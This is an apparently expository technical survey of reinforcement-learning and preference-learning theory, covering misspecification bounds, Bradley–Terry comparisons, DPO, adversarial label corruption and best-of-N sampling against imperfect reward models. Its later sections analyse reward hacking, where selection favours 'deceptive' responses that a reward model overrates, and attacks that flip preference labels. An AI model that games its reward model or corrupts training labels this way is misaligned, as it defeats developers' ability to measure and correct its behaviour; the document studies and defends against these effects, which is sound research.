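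The condition excludes the chain. In the chain, the unrecorded action is worth ten times as much as the recorded ones because its immediate reward supplies exactly the difference needed for one particular next-step value function. With a different next-step function, the backup would not be linear. Golowich and Moitra note that the inherent Bellman error in the hard problems of Wang and colleagues is at least a constant.

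Under this condition, an online learner's loss is linear in ε. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL*, study several related tasks at once and prove upper and lower bounds whose misspecification term is of order H√d·ε per task and episode. The loss in offline learning is also linear in ε when the data cover the whole state space, with a factor polynomial in d and H.

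Golowich and Moitra assume less, only that the data cover the comparator policy. Their coverage parameter takes the policy's average feature vector at each step, as in the finer measure of Jiang and Xie, and adds up the square roots of the resulting feature coverages over the steps. They give an efficient algorithm whose expected regret against any comparator is at most

coverage × polynomial in d and H × (√ε + 1/√n).

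The 1/√n term is estimation error. The √ε term remains no matter how large the dataset is, and their lower bound applies even with four actions and a coverage parameter bounded by a constant.

In a simplified version of their construction, the first step leads to one of two states, P or Q, and we cannot tell from the data which one.

| State | Features of action 1 | Features of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
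| P | (1, 1 − ε/2) | (−1, 1 + ε/2) |
| Q | (1, 1 + ε/2) | (−1, 1 − ε/2) |

The reward weights are (1, 1) or (−1, 1). Every recorded feature vector at the second step is a multiple of (0, 1), so the data determine the second weight but not the first. The comparator chooses between the actions at random. Its average feature vector is (0, 1), which the data cover well, and its expected reward is 1 under either set of weights.

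A learner that maximizes the part of the reward it knows picks the action whose second coordinate is 1 + ε/2, which is action 2 in P and action 1 in Q. If the state is P and the weights are (1, 1), the reward is −1 + 1 + ε/2, and the learner loses almost 1 relative to the comparator. The same happens in Q with weights (−1, 1). The features of P and Q differ by only ε, so replacing one state with the other is compatible with a small inherent Bellman error, but it reverses the learner's choice.

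Here the learner can randomize, as the comparator does, and lose no more than order ε. The full construction adds second-step states where randomizing loses reward. In these states, the two actions' second coordinates are 1 + ℓε and 1 − ℓε, for ℓ = 1, 2, ..., L. In the last state, choosing at random forgoes Lε of reward that the learner has enough information to get.

The learner would therefore do best to randomize at the start of the series and choose firmly at the end. But the data also don't determine which of two neighbouring states follows the first step, and the unknown weight penalizes any difference in behaviour between neighbours. A rough count based on the paper's sketch gives the rate. If the probability of the better action rises from ½ to 1 over L states, some pair of neighbours differs by at least 1/(2L), which adds a loss of order 1/L. The learner therefore loses at least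 roughly the smaller of Lε and 1/L. This lower bound is largest at L = 1/√ε, where both terms equal √ε.

An inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 can therefore cause regret on the order of 0.01, a hundred times the error. An error of 0.000001 can cause regret on the order of 0.001, a thousand times the error. The regret still goes to zero as the features improve, but halving it requires cutting the error to a quarter. No fixed multiple of ε bounds this regret, whereas √d·ε is proportional to ε.

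The algorithm that attains the √ε rate also randomizes, by adding normally distributed noise of size σ to its weights before choosing the best action. This makes its behaviour change gradually from state to state. For fixed d, the backups of this policy are linear to within an error of order ε/σ when σ is small, while the noise lowers the reward by about σ. The sum ε/σ + σ is smallest at σ = √ε, which is the same trade-off as in the lower bound.

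The rate depends on the kind of misspecification. If the backups are nearly linear under every policy in a suitable class, not only under those that maximize a linear function, existing offline algorithms have regret linear in the error with the same single-policy coverage. The lower bound also measures regret against a policy that is not optimal for its problem, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether regret linear in ε is possible when the data cover the optimal policy.

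## From observed rewards to pairwise preferences

So far every learner has observed rewards, even if only noisily or for a few actions. People who judge a language model's responses usually pick the better of two responses to the same prompt rather than score each one on a stable scale, so the learner has to infer rewards from their choices. The bandit lower bounds also apply to such data with little change, and learning from comparisons introduces some additional errors.

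### The Bradley–Terry model and the response as an action

The standard assumption about comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response a to response b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

is the logistic function. Two equally good responses each win half the time. A response that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, by 2 wins 88%, and by 5 wins 99.3%. The model therefore fixes the unit of reward, since each additional unit multiplies the odds of winning by e, or about 2.7. It leaves the zero point open. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the regret.

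We can treat a language model's task as a contextual bandit problem without horizon factors, in which the prompt is the context and the whole response is a single action. Although the model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, this treatment works because the text so far and the next token determine the next state exactly, and the human judge sees only the finished response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, each a separate action, so no learner can try them all.

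Multi-turn conversations fit the bandit model less well, because a response also affects what the user writes next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, note that the usual fine-tuning methods ignore this effect, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. They add that this practice is still correct if people prefer the response that gives up less of the total reward still attainable. The learned function then approximates the optimal advantage, which is the value of a response minus the value of the best available one, assuming optimal choices afterwards. Choosing the response with the highest advantage at each turn is optimal, and the total loss is the sum of the losses at each turn. The bandit bounds then apply to each turn, with the advantage in place of the reward.

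### Simulating comparisons with reward queries

The lower bounds transfer to preferences by a short argument, which we derive here rather than take from a published theorem. Suppose an algorithm learns from comparisons, and we can query noiseless rewards. We can then run the algorithm without a human judge. When it asks us to compare a and b, we query both rewards and answer that a is preferred with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). These answers have exactly the Bradley–Terry distribution, so the algorithm does as well as it would with real comparisons.

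An algorithm that needs m comparisons can therefore be turned into a reward learner that needs at most 2m queries. If every reward learner needs at least q queries, every preference learner needs at least q/2 comparisons. The argument does not work in reverse, because comparisons contain less information than noiseless rewards.

Applied to the hidden-action problem of Lattimore and colleagues, this would turn their minimum of (k+1)/2 expected queries into (k+1)/4 comparisons. But their count is for learners that never fail, and no finite number of random answers can make a preference learner certain. We need the version that allows occasional failure, and for comparisons it has a direct proof. A comparison between two worthless actions is a fair coin toss, wherever the reward is hidden. Since m comparisons involve at most 2m actions, they include the hidden one with probability at most 2m/k,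 and a final guess adds at most 1/k. A learner that succeeds with probability 0.9 for every placement of the reward therefore needs at least

m ≥ (0.9k − 1)/2

comparisons. This is about 0.45k, half of the 0.9k queries that Du and colleagues proved for rewards. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 3ε, the construction has about 1.1 million actions, so the learner needs about 480,000 comparisons.

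Asking several people about the same pair does not help, because the simulation can store the two rewards and reuse them. The bound applies to the number of different responses compared, however many labels each pair receives. Ranking several responses at once does not avoid the bound either, because we can simulate a ranking of K responses with K queries. The minimum number of rankings is therefore at least 1/K times the minimum number of queries.

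The same simulation works for fixed datasets. In the earlier problem with 100 recorded and 100 unseen actions, every recorded action has reward 0, so any comparison between two of them is a fair coin toss in all 100 possible problems. This means that when ε is 0.05, every algorithm has a regret of at least 0.495 in at least one of these problems, even with unlimited comparisons. The factor √C from feature coverage is therefore unavoidable with preferences, as it is with rewards.

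Coverage can be worse with comparisons than with observed rewards, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) therefore measure coverage using the differences between the features of the compared items. In the earlier example, rewards were observed at features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an unseen third action with features (1, 1) had a feature coverage of 4. Suppose the data instead contain only comparisons of the first two actions. Adding a constant c to both weights then leaves the predicted preference between them unchanged, but it raises their predicted rewards by c and that of the third action by 2c. The data therefore cannot show whether the third action is better. The coverage is infinite, and the learner can fail even when the problem is realizable.

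When the problem is realizable and the learner can choose its comparisons freely, only estimation error remains. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that chooses two actions in each round and observes which one wins. They prove that regret over n rounds is at least of order √(dn), and they give an algorithm that attains this rate up to a logarithm of the number of actions. The average regret per round is then about √(d/n), which goes to zero as n grows.

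### Strong preferences and the slope of the logistic function

To recover a reward difference from a preference probability, the learner has to invert the logistic function. At a reward difference of R, this function has slope

1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)).

A small error in the probability causes an error in the reward difference that is larger by a factor of 1/slope. This factor is 4 when the responses are equally good, about 150 at R = 5, and about 22,000 at R = 10. The table shows the effect of a probability error of 0.001.

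| True difference R | Preference probability | Inverse slope | Reward error if 0.001 too low | Reward error if 0.001 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 4 | −0.004 | +0.004 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | 9.5 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 150 | −0.14 | +0.16 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 405 | −0.34 | +0.52 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 1,099 | −0.74 | unlimited |

In the last row, the estimated probability exceeds 1, and no finite reward difference fits it.

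If the 0.001 is estimation error, more data will remove it, but the amount needed grows quickly with R. Estimating a reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons at R = 0 and 15,000 at R = 5. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes that under the Bradley–Terry model, the sample size needed for maximum likelihood grows exponentially with the largest reward.

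Some errors in the probabilities persist even with unlimited data. Suppose that people press the wrong button in one comparison out of a thousand. A true preference of 99.33% then appears in the data as 99.23%, and the learner infers a difference of 4.86 instead of 5. At this error rate, the inferred difference cannot exceed 6.9, however large the true difference is.

An error like this rarely changes which of two directly compared responses looks better. It matters more when the learner ranks two good responses, A and B, that it has compared only with a third, C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward differences add up, so the preference between A and B follows from the preferences between each of them and C. The first theorem in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this inferred preference can be arbitrarily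 sensitive to one of the other two as that one approaches certainty.

In their example, A beats C in 99% of comparisons and C beats B in 2%. A is then 4.60 above C and B is 3.89 above C, so A should beat B 67% of the time. If training changes the 99% to 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper gives 96%, but its formula yields 99.5%.) If training changes the 99% to 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. At the original values, the prediction changes about 22 times as fast as the probability that A beats C.

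Comparing responses of similar quality reduces the problem. We can measure a difference of 5 in five steps of 1 if suitable intermediate responses exist. An error of 0.001 in each probability then adds up to at most about 0.026, compared with 0.16 for the direct comparison. With the same total number of comparisons, the five steps reduce the variance from sampling noise by only about 15%. The advantage grows with the difference. Measuring a difference of 10 in ten steps gives a variance about 43 times smaller than comparing directly.

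The logistic function's slope is at most ¼, so if a reward class contains a function within ε of the true reward, that function predicts every preference probability to within ε/2. A learner with exact probabilities can also compute the true reward differences for all recorded pairs. The slope therefore does not by itself increase the misspecification error, but it matters when the learner selects a function from the class by how well it predicts preferences.

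### Maximum likelihood and the choice of pairs

Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, which selects the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With unlimited data, this function minimizes

Σ n(a, b) · KL(p(a, b), q(a, b)),

where n(a, b) is the share of comparisons between a and b, p is the true preference probability and q the predicted one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)) measures how poorly q describes a coin whose true bias is p. If the reward class contains the truth, every divergence can be zero and the shares do not matter, provided that the pairs determine the reward. Under misspecification, reducing the error on one pair can increase it on another, and the shares decide which error is worse.

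*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability under the reference policy as the reward, where β controls how far the model may move from that policy. The reward class is then every function the language model can express in this way. It usually excludes the true reward, since there are far more responses than parameters.

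Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, after subtracting a constant, and a policy with a single parameter. When β is large, the expressible rewards are approximately

(α, −α, 0) for any number α.

If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, maximum likelihood sets α close to 1, which fits that pair. The second response, which is the best, then gets the lowest learned reward, −1. Training makes it less likely, and the expected true reward falls below that of the reference policy. This happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

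An ordinary reward model with a single feature, equal to 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses, fails in the same way. If the three pairs are equally common, the feature's weight α is about −0.43 and the model correctly ranks the second response first. Once the first and third responses are compared more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs, α becomes positive and the ranking reverses, even though people's preferences are the same.

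The example does not show amplification in the sense used so far. The best approximant is off by 0.75, so the 2ε benchmark allows a regret of 1.5, and choosing the first response loses only 1. But the regret from maximum likelihood can exceed the benchmark in other cases, because maximum likelihood gives little weight to errors on strong preferences. For a small error e in a reward difference, the divergence is about ½e² times the slope. At R = 5, an error gets about 1/38 of the weight of the same error between two equally good responses.

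In the following invented example, V and W are equally poor responses, X and Y are good ones, and Z is bad. The data contain the three listed pairs in equal shares, and the reward class contains only the functions f and g.

| Pair | True difference | Difference under f | Difference under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and W | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| X and Z | 5 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Y and Z | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Sum of divergences | | 0.00128 | 0.00099 |

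The function f is within 0.1 of the truth everywhere, and maximizing it selects Y, the best response. But g has the lower sum of divergences, so with enough data maximum likelihood returns g. Maximizing g selects X, with a regret of 0.4, twice the 2ε bound of 0.2 for f. Least squares on the three reward differences would have returned f.

The method causes this failure, not the data, as with least squares in the offline setting. A learner could estimate the difference between X and Z from how often each wins, then compare both candidates with that estimate. Gopalan and colleagues instead repair DPO by adding auxiliary variables that enlarge the set of rewards it can express. In their experiments, the modified method matches held-out human preferences more often than DPO does. Their counterexample concerns one estimation method, so it is not a lower bound for every learner with a misspecified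 reward class, but the simulation argument provides such a bound.

### Altered labels

Errors can also enter through the labels, even when the reward class contains the truth. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary inspect a dataset and replace a fraction of it at will. Their symbol for this fraction is ε, but here it will be λ, because it is not a misspecification error. In a linear MDP, a decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features, they prove that every algorithm can have regret of order

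d·H·λ

over H steps, even with infinite data. This holds even if the learner chooses how to distribute the data before seeing any.

The proof uses the case where each action in each state has its own feature. With a single step, there are d actions, and at least one of them makes up no more than 1/d of the data. The adversary uses its entire budget on this action and can raise its average reward by dλ. Suppose another action is truly better by dλ/2. The learner cannot tell whether the first action really has the higher reward or the adversary has altered its data, and either choice loses dλ/2 in one of the two cases.

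For example, suppose each of 100 actions has 1,000 observations, with rewards of 0 or 1, and the adversary can alter 0.1% of all observations. It can place all 100 alterations on one action and shift that action's average by 0.1. Zhang and colleagues compare the learner's task to estimating d separate averages from one mixed dataset, where the adversary can choose which average to attack. When d reaches 1/λ, no useful guarantee is possible. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, robust methods achieve an error that does not grow with the dimension.

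The misspecification error ε limits the error at every action, whereas λ limits only the total over the dataset. This changes the power of d. In the proof of the √d guarantee, the error at each action shifted a prediction in proportion to the action's share of the data and its influence c(a), and errors of up to ε everywhere added up to at most √d·ε. If an adversary changes a fraction λ of the rewards by at most 1 each, the errors weighted by their shares of the data add up to at most λ. In an optimal design no influence c(a) exceeds d, so the shift is at most dλ. For 100 features, an ε of 0.001 can shift a prediction by 0.01, while a λ of 0.001 can shift it by 0.1. (This comparison is derived here and covers altered rewards only.)

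Misspecification and adversarial changes also need different remedies. Plenty of data on every action removes the harm from misspecification but not from an adversary's changes. A richer reward class may reduce ε, but it raises d and does not reduce λ. Random errors are less harmful than targeted changes. If every label has the same chance λ < ½ of being wrong, each preference probability moves toward 50%, but the preferred response in each pair stays the same.

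Later results use slightly different measures of corruption. Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure the total corruption ζ over n episodes. For linear MDPs, corruption adds a term of order ζd/n to their algorithm's suboptimality, which matches the known lower bound. If ζ is λn, this term is dλ, as before. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024), the lower bound for fixed datasets grows with the inverse of a coverage coefficient, so coverage again replaces dimension. Zhang and colleagues prove that when coverage is incomplete, no offline algorithm can in general adapt to an unknown λ, so the learner also has to know how much corruption to expect.

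When rewards are inferred from preferences, the inverse slope of the logistic function multiplies the error from corrupted labels. Suppose each of 100 responses with rewards near 5 appears only in comparisons with a baseline of reward 0, and each response gets 1% of the comparisons. An adversary who can change one label in 100,000 overall can change one in 1,000 of the labels for a single response. This shifts its preference probability by 0.001 and its inferred reward by about 0.16. If another response is truly better by 0.08, the learner cannot tell which of the two is better, by the argument of Zhang and colleagues. Comparing the two responses directly would reduce the inverse slope from 150 to about 4.

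Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, prove a bound of this kind for learners that choose their comparisons. If an adversary may flip up to C labels over n rounds, regret can be forced to be at least of order

(d√n + dC)/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the function that converts reward differences into probabilities. Their algorithm attains this rate up to logarithms when it knows C. The flips become the larger term once there are more than √n of them, or 1,000 in a million rounds.

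The lower bound uses a constructed function whose slope is κ even when the two actions are equally good. It therefore does not apply directly to the logistic function, which is steepest when the actions are equally good. Di and colleagues give a second algorithm that exploits this steepness. As the algorithm improves, it increasingly compares good actions with each other, and 1/κ disappears from the term that grows with √n. The factor 1/κ remains in the upper bound for the corruption term, because an adversary who sees the chosen pair can flip preferences only in rounds where the slope is small.

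For fixed preference data, Mandal and colleagues study an adversary who can change both the labels and the features in a fraction λ of the comparisons. Their learner fits a reward function to the fraction 1 − λ of comparisons that agree best with it. It then chooses a policy pessimistically, allowing for other reward functions that fit almost as well. The guarantee also includes factors for dimension, horizon, data coverage and slope, but the last column gives only the part that depends on λ.

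| What the data cover | Dependence on λ | At λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| All feature directions | λ·exp(√log(1/λ)) | 0.002 |
| The feature differences that matter for the comparator | λ^(1/4) | 0.1 |
| The same differences, with a further condition on the comparator's average features | √λ | 0.01 |

These are upper bounds, so they do not show that the slower rates are unavoidable. Mandal and colleagues attribute the fourth root to the fact that their second method gets only a policy and an estimate of that policy's value from an existing robust algorithm. Under the last condition, they design an algorithm that also returns the direction in which this value changes with the reward weights, and this improves the rate to √λ.

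### People who disagree

Even when people label their preferences honestly, a learner with the wrong model of how they choose can misinterpret the labels, though the consequences are sometimes mild. Knox and colleagues consider a learner that assumes people compare the rewards earned in two short stretches of behaviour, when they actually compare how far each stretch falls short of optimal. If the learner recovers the resulting advantage function exactly and uses it as a reward, the optimal policies stay the same. Approximation errors can change the optimal policies when the highest estimated advantage in some state is not zero.

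Pooling people with different preferences causes a larger loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume each person's comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model in which that person's utilities, between 0 and 1, are multiplied by a number β (unrelated to the β in DPO). A standard method fits one reward function to everybody's comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data.

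The difficulty arises because the logistic function flattens as the utility difference grows. With β = 10, a person with a utility difference of 1 prefers the better response almost 100% of the time, while a person with a difference of 0.23 already prefers it 91% of the time. The first person has more than four times as much at stake but hardly more influence on the data.

A hypothetical population turns this into a hidden-action problem. Suppose that 45% of people assign utility 1 to response A and 0 to every other response, while the remaining 55% assign 0 to A and 0.23 to each of the others. A has an average utility of 0.45, and every other response has 0.127. Yet A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and adjusting the 0.23 slightly makes it exactly half. The other responses also tie with one another. If each person makes a single comparison, the data are therefore all fair coin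 tosses. If A is placed at random among 1,000 responses, a learner has a one in 1,000 chance of picking it, and otherwise gets 0.32 less average utility than A provides.

The reward class may contain the average utility exactly in this example, so ε is zero. The learner fails because no single set of rewards that explains the pooled comparisons has to agree with the average utility. If the group that values A becomes very small and the utility of the other responses falls so that all pairs still tie, the ratio between the best average utility and the rest approaches

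(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distortion of every method when each person makes one comparison. The bound is about 5 for β = 10 and does not grow with the number of responses. If people always chose the response they prefer, distortion would instead be at least of order √k for k responses, because their choices would contain no information about the strength of their preferences.

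Standard reward fitting performs worse than this minimum. If the policy can choose any response, reward fitting has a distortion of at least about β and at most order β². In practice, developers also limit how far the policy may move from the reference policy. When Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within the same limit, the worst-case distortion of reward fitting grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, no function of β bounds this distortion. DPO has the same distortion as reward fitting in their analysis.

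Nash learning from human feedback attains the minimum of about β/2 in all these cases. It looks for a distribution over responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other distribution within the limit, and it fits no reward function. The guarantee covers disagreement between people, not misspecified features. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, with a policy that can assign any probabilities to the responses, and do not study how a learner generalizes from the comparisons it has seen to other prompts.

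## Optimizing an imperfect reward model of language-model responses

Developers optimize a language model's responses against a reward model either by training the language model further or by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Huang and colleagues study the second method. Their learner gets a fixed reward model and no further labels, so any loss comes from how it uses the scores.

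### A rare kind of response

For a single prompt, the reference policy gives response y with probability π_ref(y). The reward model assigns it a score r̂(y), and its true reward is r(y). Both lie between 0 and a known maximum, which is 1 in the examples below. The learner may draw as many responses as it likes and look up their scores and probabilities. The reward model's mean squared error is

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r(y))² over responses from the reference policy,

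and Huang and colleagues define the coverage of a comparator policy π as

C = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π.

Here ε is a root-mean-square error, not a worst-case one. C is the average of the density ratio, whereas density-ratio coverage is its maximum, which can be much larger. Suppose a policy samples from the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one fixed response, which the reference policy gives once in a million draws. The maximum density ratio is about 10,000, but the average is about 101.

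Proposition 2.3 of the paper holds for every reference policy and every C from 16 up to the largest coverage any policy can have. For every algorithm there are a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε and a comparator with coverage at most C such that

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C·ε²).

With C = 400 and ε = 0.02 the bound is 0.1, or five times ε.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives an unusual kind of response once in 400 draws, and the reward model scores every response 0.5. Ordinary responses are worth 0.5, but the unusual ones are worth 0.9 in one version of the problem and 0.1 in the other. In both versions the mean squared error is 0.4²/400 = 0.0004, so ε is 0.02. The learner sees only scores of 0.5 in either version, so drawing more responses doesn't help it tell the two apart.

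If the learner gives an unusual response with probability q, it loses 0.4(1 − q) in the first version against a comparator that always gives one, with a coverage of 400. In the second version, it loses 0.4q against a comparator that never gives one, with a coverage just above 1. At least one of these losses is 0.2 or more, which is twice the bound in the proposition. The proposition also has to hold for reference policies that have no set of responses with a probability of exactly 1/C.

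The published proof starts from the policy that the algorithm produces when all scores are equal. It then constructs a true reward that is higher where the comparator is more likely than the algorithm to respond, and lower where it is less likely. An algorithm that strays far from the reference policy loses to the reference policy itself, and one that stays close loses to a comparator that strays. (The proof sets all scores to 0, which makes some true rewards negative, although the framework excludes negative rewards. Starting from 0.5, as in the example, avoids this when the deviations are small enough.)

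This is consistent with the 2ε benchmark, because the worst-case error in the example is 0.4, which allows a regret of up to 0.8. The example has no features, so dimension has no effect.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include a good response, but also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.

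In a second invented example, 5% of the reference policy's responses are good, with a true reward of 0.9. One in 2,500 is deceptive, with a true reward of 0 but a reward-model score of 1. The rest have a true reward of 0.5. The reward model scores every response correctly except the deceptive ones, so ε is again 0.02.

| N | Average score | Average true reward | Chance of returning a deceptive response |
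|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.4% |
| 79 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 98% |

The true reward peaks at N = 79 and then falls almost to zero, while the score keeps rising. A developer who watches only the scores would not see this decline, which is known as reward hacking or overoptimization.

Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound with one term for each effect. If N is at least of order C·log(1/ε), the regret is at most a constant times

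C·log(1/ε)/N + √N·ε.

The first term accounts for the risk that the N candidates include nothing as good as the comparator's responses, and the second accounts for overrated responses. Best-of-N has N chances to draw a given response, so it returns that response at most N times as often as the reference policy produces it. The mean squared error over returned responses is therefore at most N·ε², so the average gap between score and true reward is at most √N·ε.

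Ignoring constants and logarithms, the terms are equal when N = (C/ε)^(2/3), and each is then (C·ε²)^(1/3). For C = 400 and ε = 0.02, N is about 740 and the bound is 0.54, while √(C·ε²) is 0.40. For the same C and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.074 and the square root is 0.020.

The paper also proves that best-of-N cannot do better in general. Even when C is bounded up to logarithmic factors, the regret of best-of-N can be of order ε^(2/3) for every choice of N. Two more invented problems give a simplified version of the argument.

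- In the first problem the reward model is perfect. One response in 4N² is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The comparator gives a valuable response with probability 1/(2N), and its coverage is below 2. The N candidates include a valuable response with probability at most 1/(4N), so best-of-N loses at least 1/(4N).
- In the second, one response in N scores slightly higher than all the others but is worth ε√N less than its score. The other responses are all equally good, and the model scores them correctly. Best-of-N returns an overrated response at least 63% of the time. It therefore loses about 0.63·ε√N against a comparator that avoids them, whose coverage is close to 1.

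Raising N reduces the loss in the first problem and increases it in the second. With ε = 0.001, the losses are equal at N ≈ 54, so best-of-N loses at least 4.6ε in one of the two problems, whatever N the developer chooses. With ε = 0.000001, it loses at least 46ε in one of them.

In the first problem, the comparator's density ratio is small on average but has a large maximum, 2N. Best-of-N does well when the maximum is moderate. If the maximum is C∞, choosing N of order C∞·log(1/ε) gives regret of order √(C∞·ε²·log(1/ε)), which has the same form as the lower bound except for the logarithm.

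### A penalty on the policy's own coverage

N has two jobs in best-of-N, since it sets both how widely the learner searches and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate them in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy π that maximizes

average score of π − (β/2)·(C(π) − 1),

where C(π) is the coverage of π itself and β sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity (C(π) − 1)/2 is their chi-squared divergence between π and the reference policy.

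A short calculation shows why this penalty fits a squared error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score of any policy π differs from its average true reward by at most ε√C(π). For any positive β,

ε√C(π) ≤ (β/2)·C(π) + ε²/(2β).

So if we subtract the right-hand side from the average score, we get a lower bound on the true reward. The policy that maximizes the penalized score also maximizes this lower bound, which is the pessimism of the offline setting applied to whole policies. Against a comparator with coverage C, its regret is at most

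ε√C + (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β).

At β = ε/√C this equals 2ε√C, which matches the lower bound of Proposition 2.3 up to a factor of eight. In the two problems where best-of-N failed, C is below 2 and the guarantee is about 2.8ε. These constants come from the calculation here and apply to the exact maximizer. The paper's theorem has the same three terms up to constants and also covers sampling error.

The maximizing policy has a simple form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by

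(r̂(y) − λ)/β if the score exceeds λ, and by 0 otherwise,

with the threshold λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. To sample from it, the algorithm draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a second batch of N and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its multiplier, returning the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw from the reference policy.

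In the example with deceptive responses, the comparator that always gives a good response has C = 20, so the suggested β is about 0.0045. The penalized policy then gives a good response 98.3% of the time and a deceptive one 1.7% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.885, which is slightly better than best-of-N at its peak and doesn't fall at N = 10,000 or beyond. However, if β is below 0.00004, the policy gives only deceptive responses.

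The theorem requires N to be at least of order 1/β, or √C/ε at the best β, up to logarithms. Some requirement of this kind is unavoidable, because with at most about 1/ε draws any algorithm can have regret of order 1/N, up to logarithms, even against a well-covered comparator. The guarantee holds for every larger N, though performance that starts out better than the guarantee may still decline towards it. Setting β optimally requires knowing both ε and C, and the learner can't measure either from scores alone. Best-of-N misses the optimal rate even when both are known.

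Developers more often penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂(y)/β). This penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. If a policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, its Kullback–Leibler divergence is 13.8 and its chi-squared divergence is about 500,000. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in some cases, no choice of β achieves the optimal guarantee with the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Their method for sampling from the resulting policy can also take on the order of exp(1/β) draws. At β = 0.05, exp(1/β) is about 485 million, while 1/β is 20.

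In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead build the pessimism into the reward model. They fine-tune an ordinary reward model to lower the score of whatever best-of-N currently selects, relative to a reference policy's responses, while still predicting the recorded preferences. They prove that best-of-N with this model does about as well as best-of-N with any other reward model whose selections the data cover. On TL;DR, a standard summarization dataset, the fine-tuning raised the win rate of best-of-N against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. They also trained a policy on the pessimistic model with no Kullback–Leibler penalty. The policy moved far from the data and still performed well, which suggests that distance from the reference policy matters mainly because ordinary reward models are unreliable far from that policy.

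### Experiments with language models

Huang and colleagues tested both selection methods on questions with known answers, so the true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used about 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and about 100 questions each in college mathematics and college chemistry from MMLU. For each question they generated about 20,000 responses from a small open model, then applied both methods to 50 random subsets of each size N. The four reward models ranged in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, which is based on a model with 8 billion.

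The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the reference policy, with standard errors. N is 8,192.

| Reference policy | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 ± 0.9 | −3.1 ± 1.2 | 4.8 ± 0.8 | 5.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.8 |
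| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 ± 1.3 | −4.4 ± 1.9 | 29.7 ± 1.2 | 30.5 ± 1.4 |

With the OASST reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses (best-of-N) was worse than taking a single random response, and pessimism prevented this loss. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N did not have this problem, and pessimism reduced accuracy somewhat.

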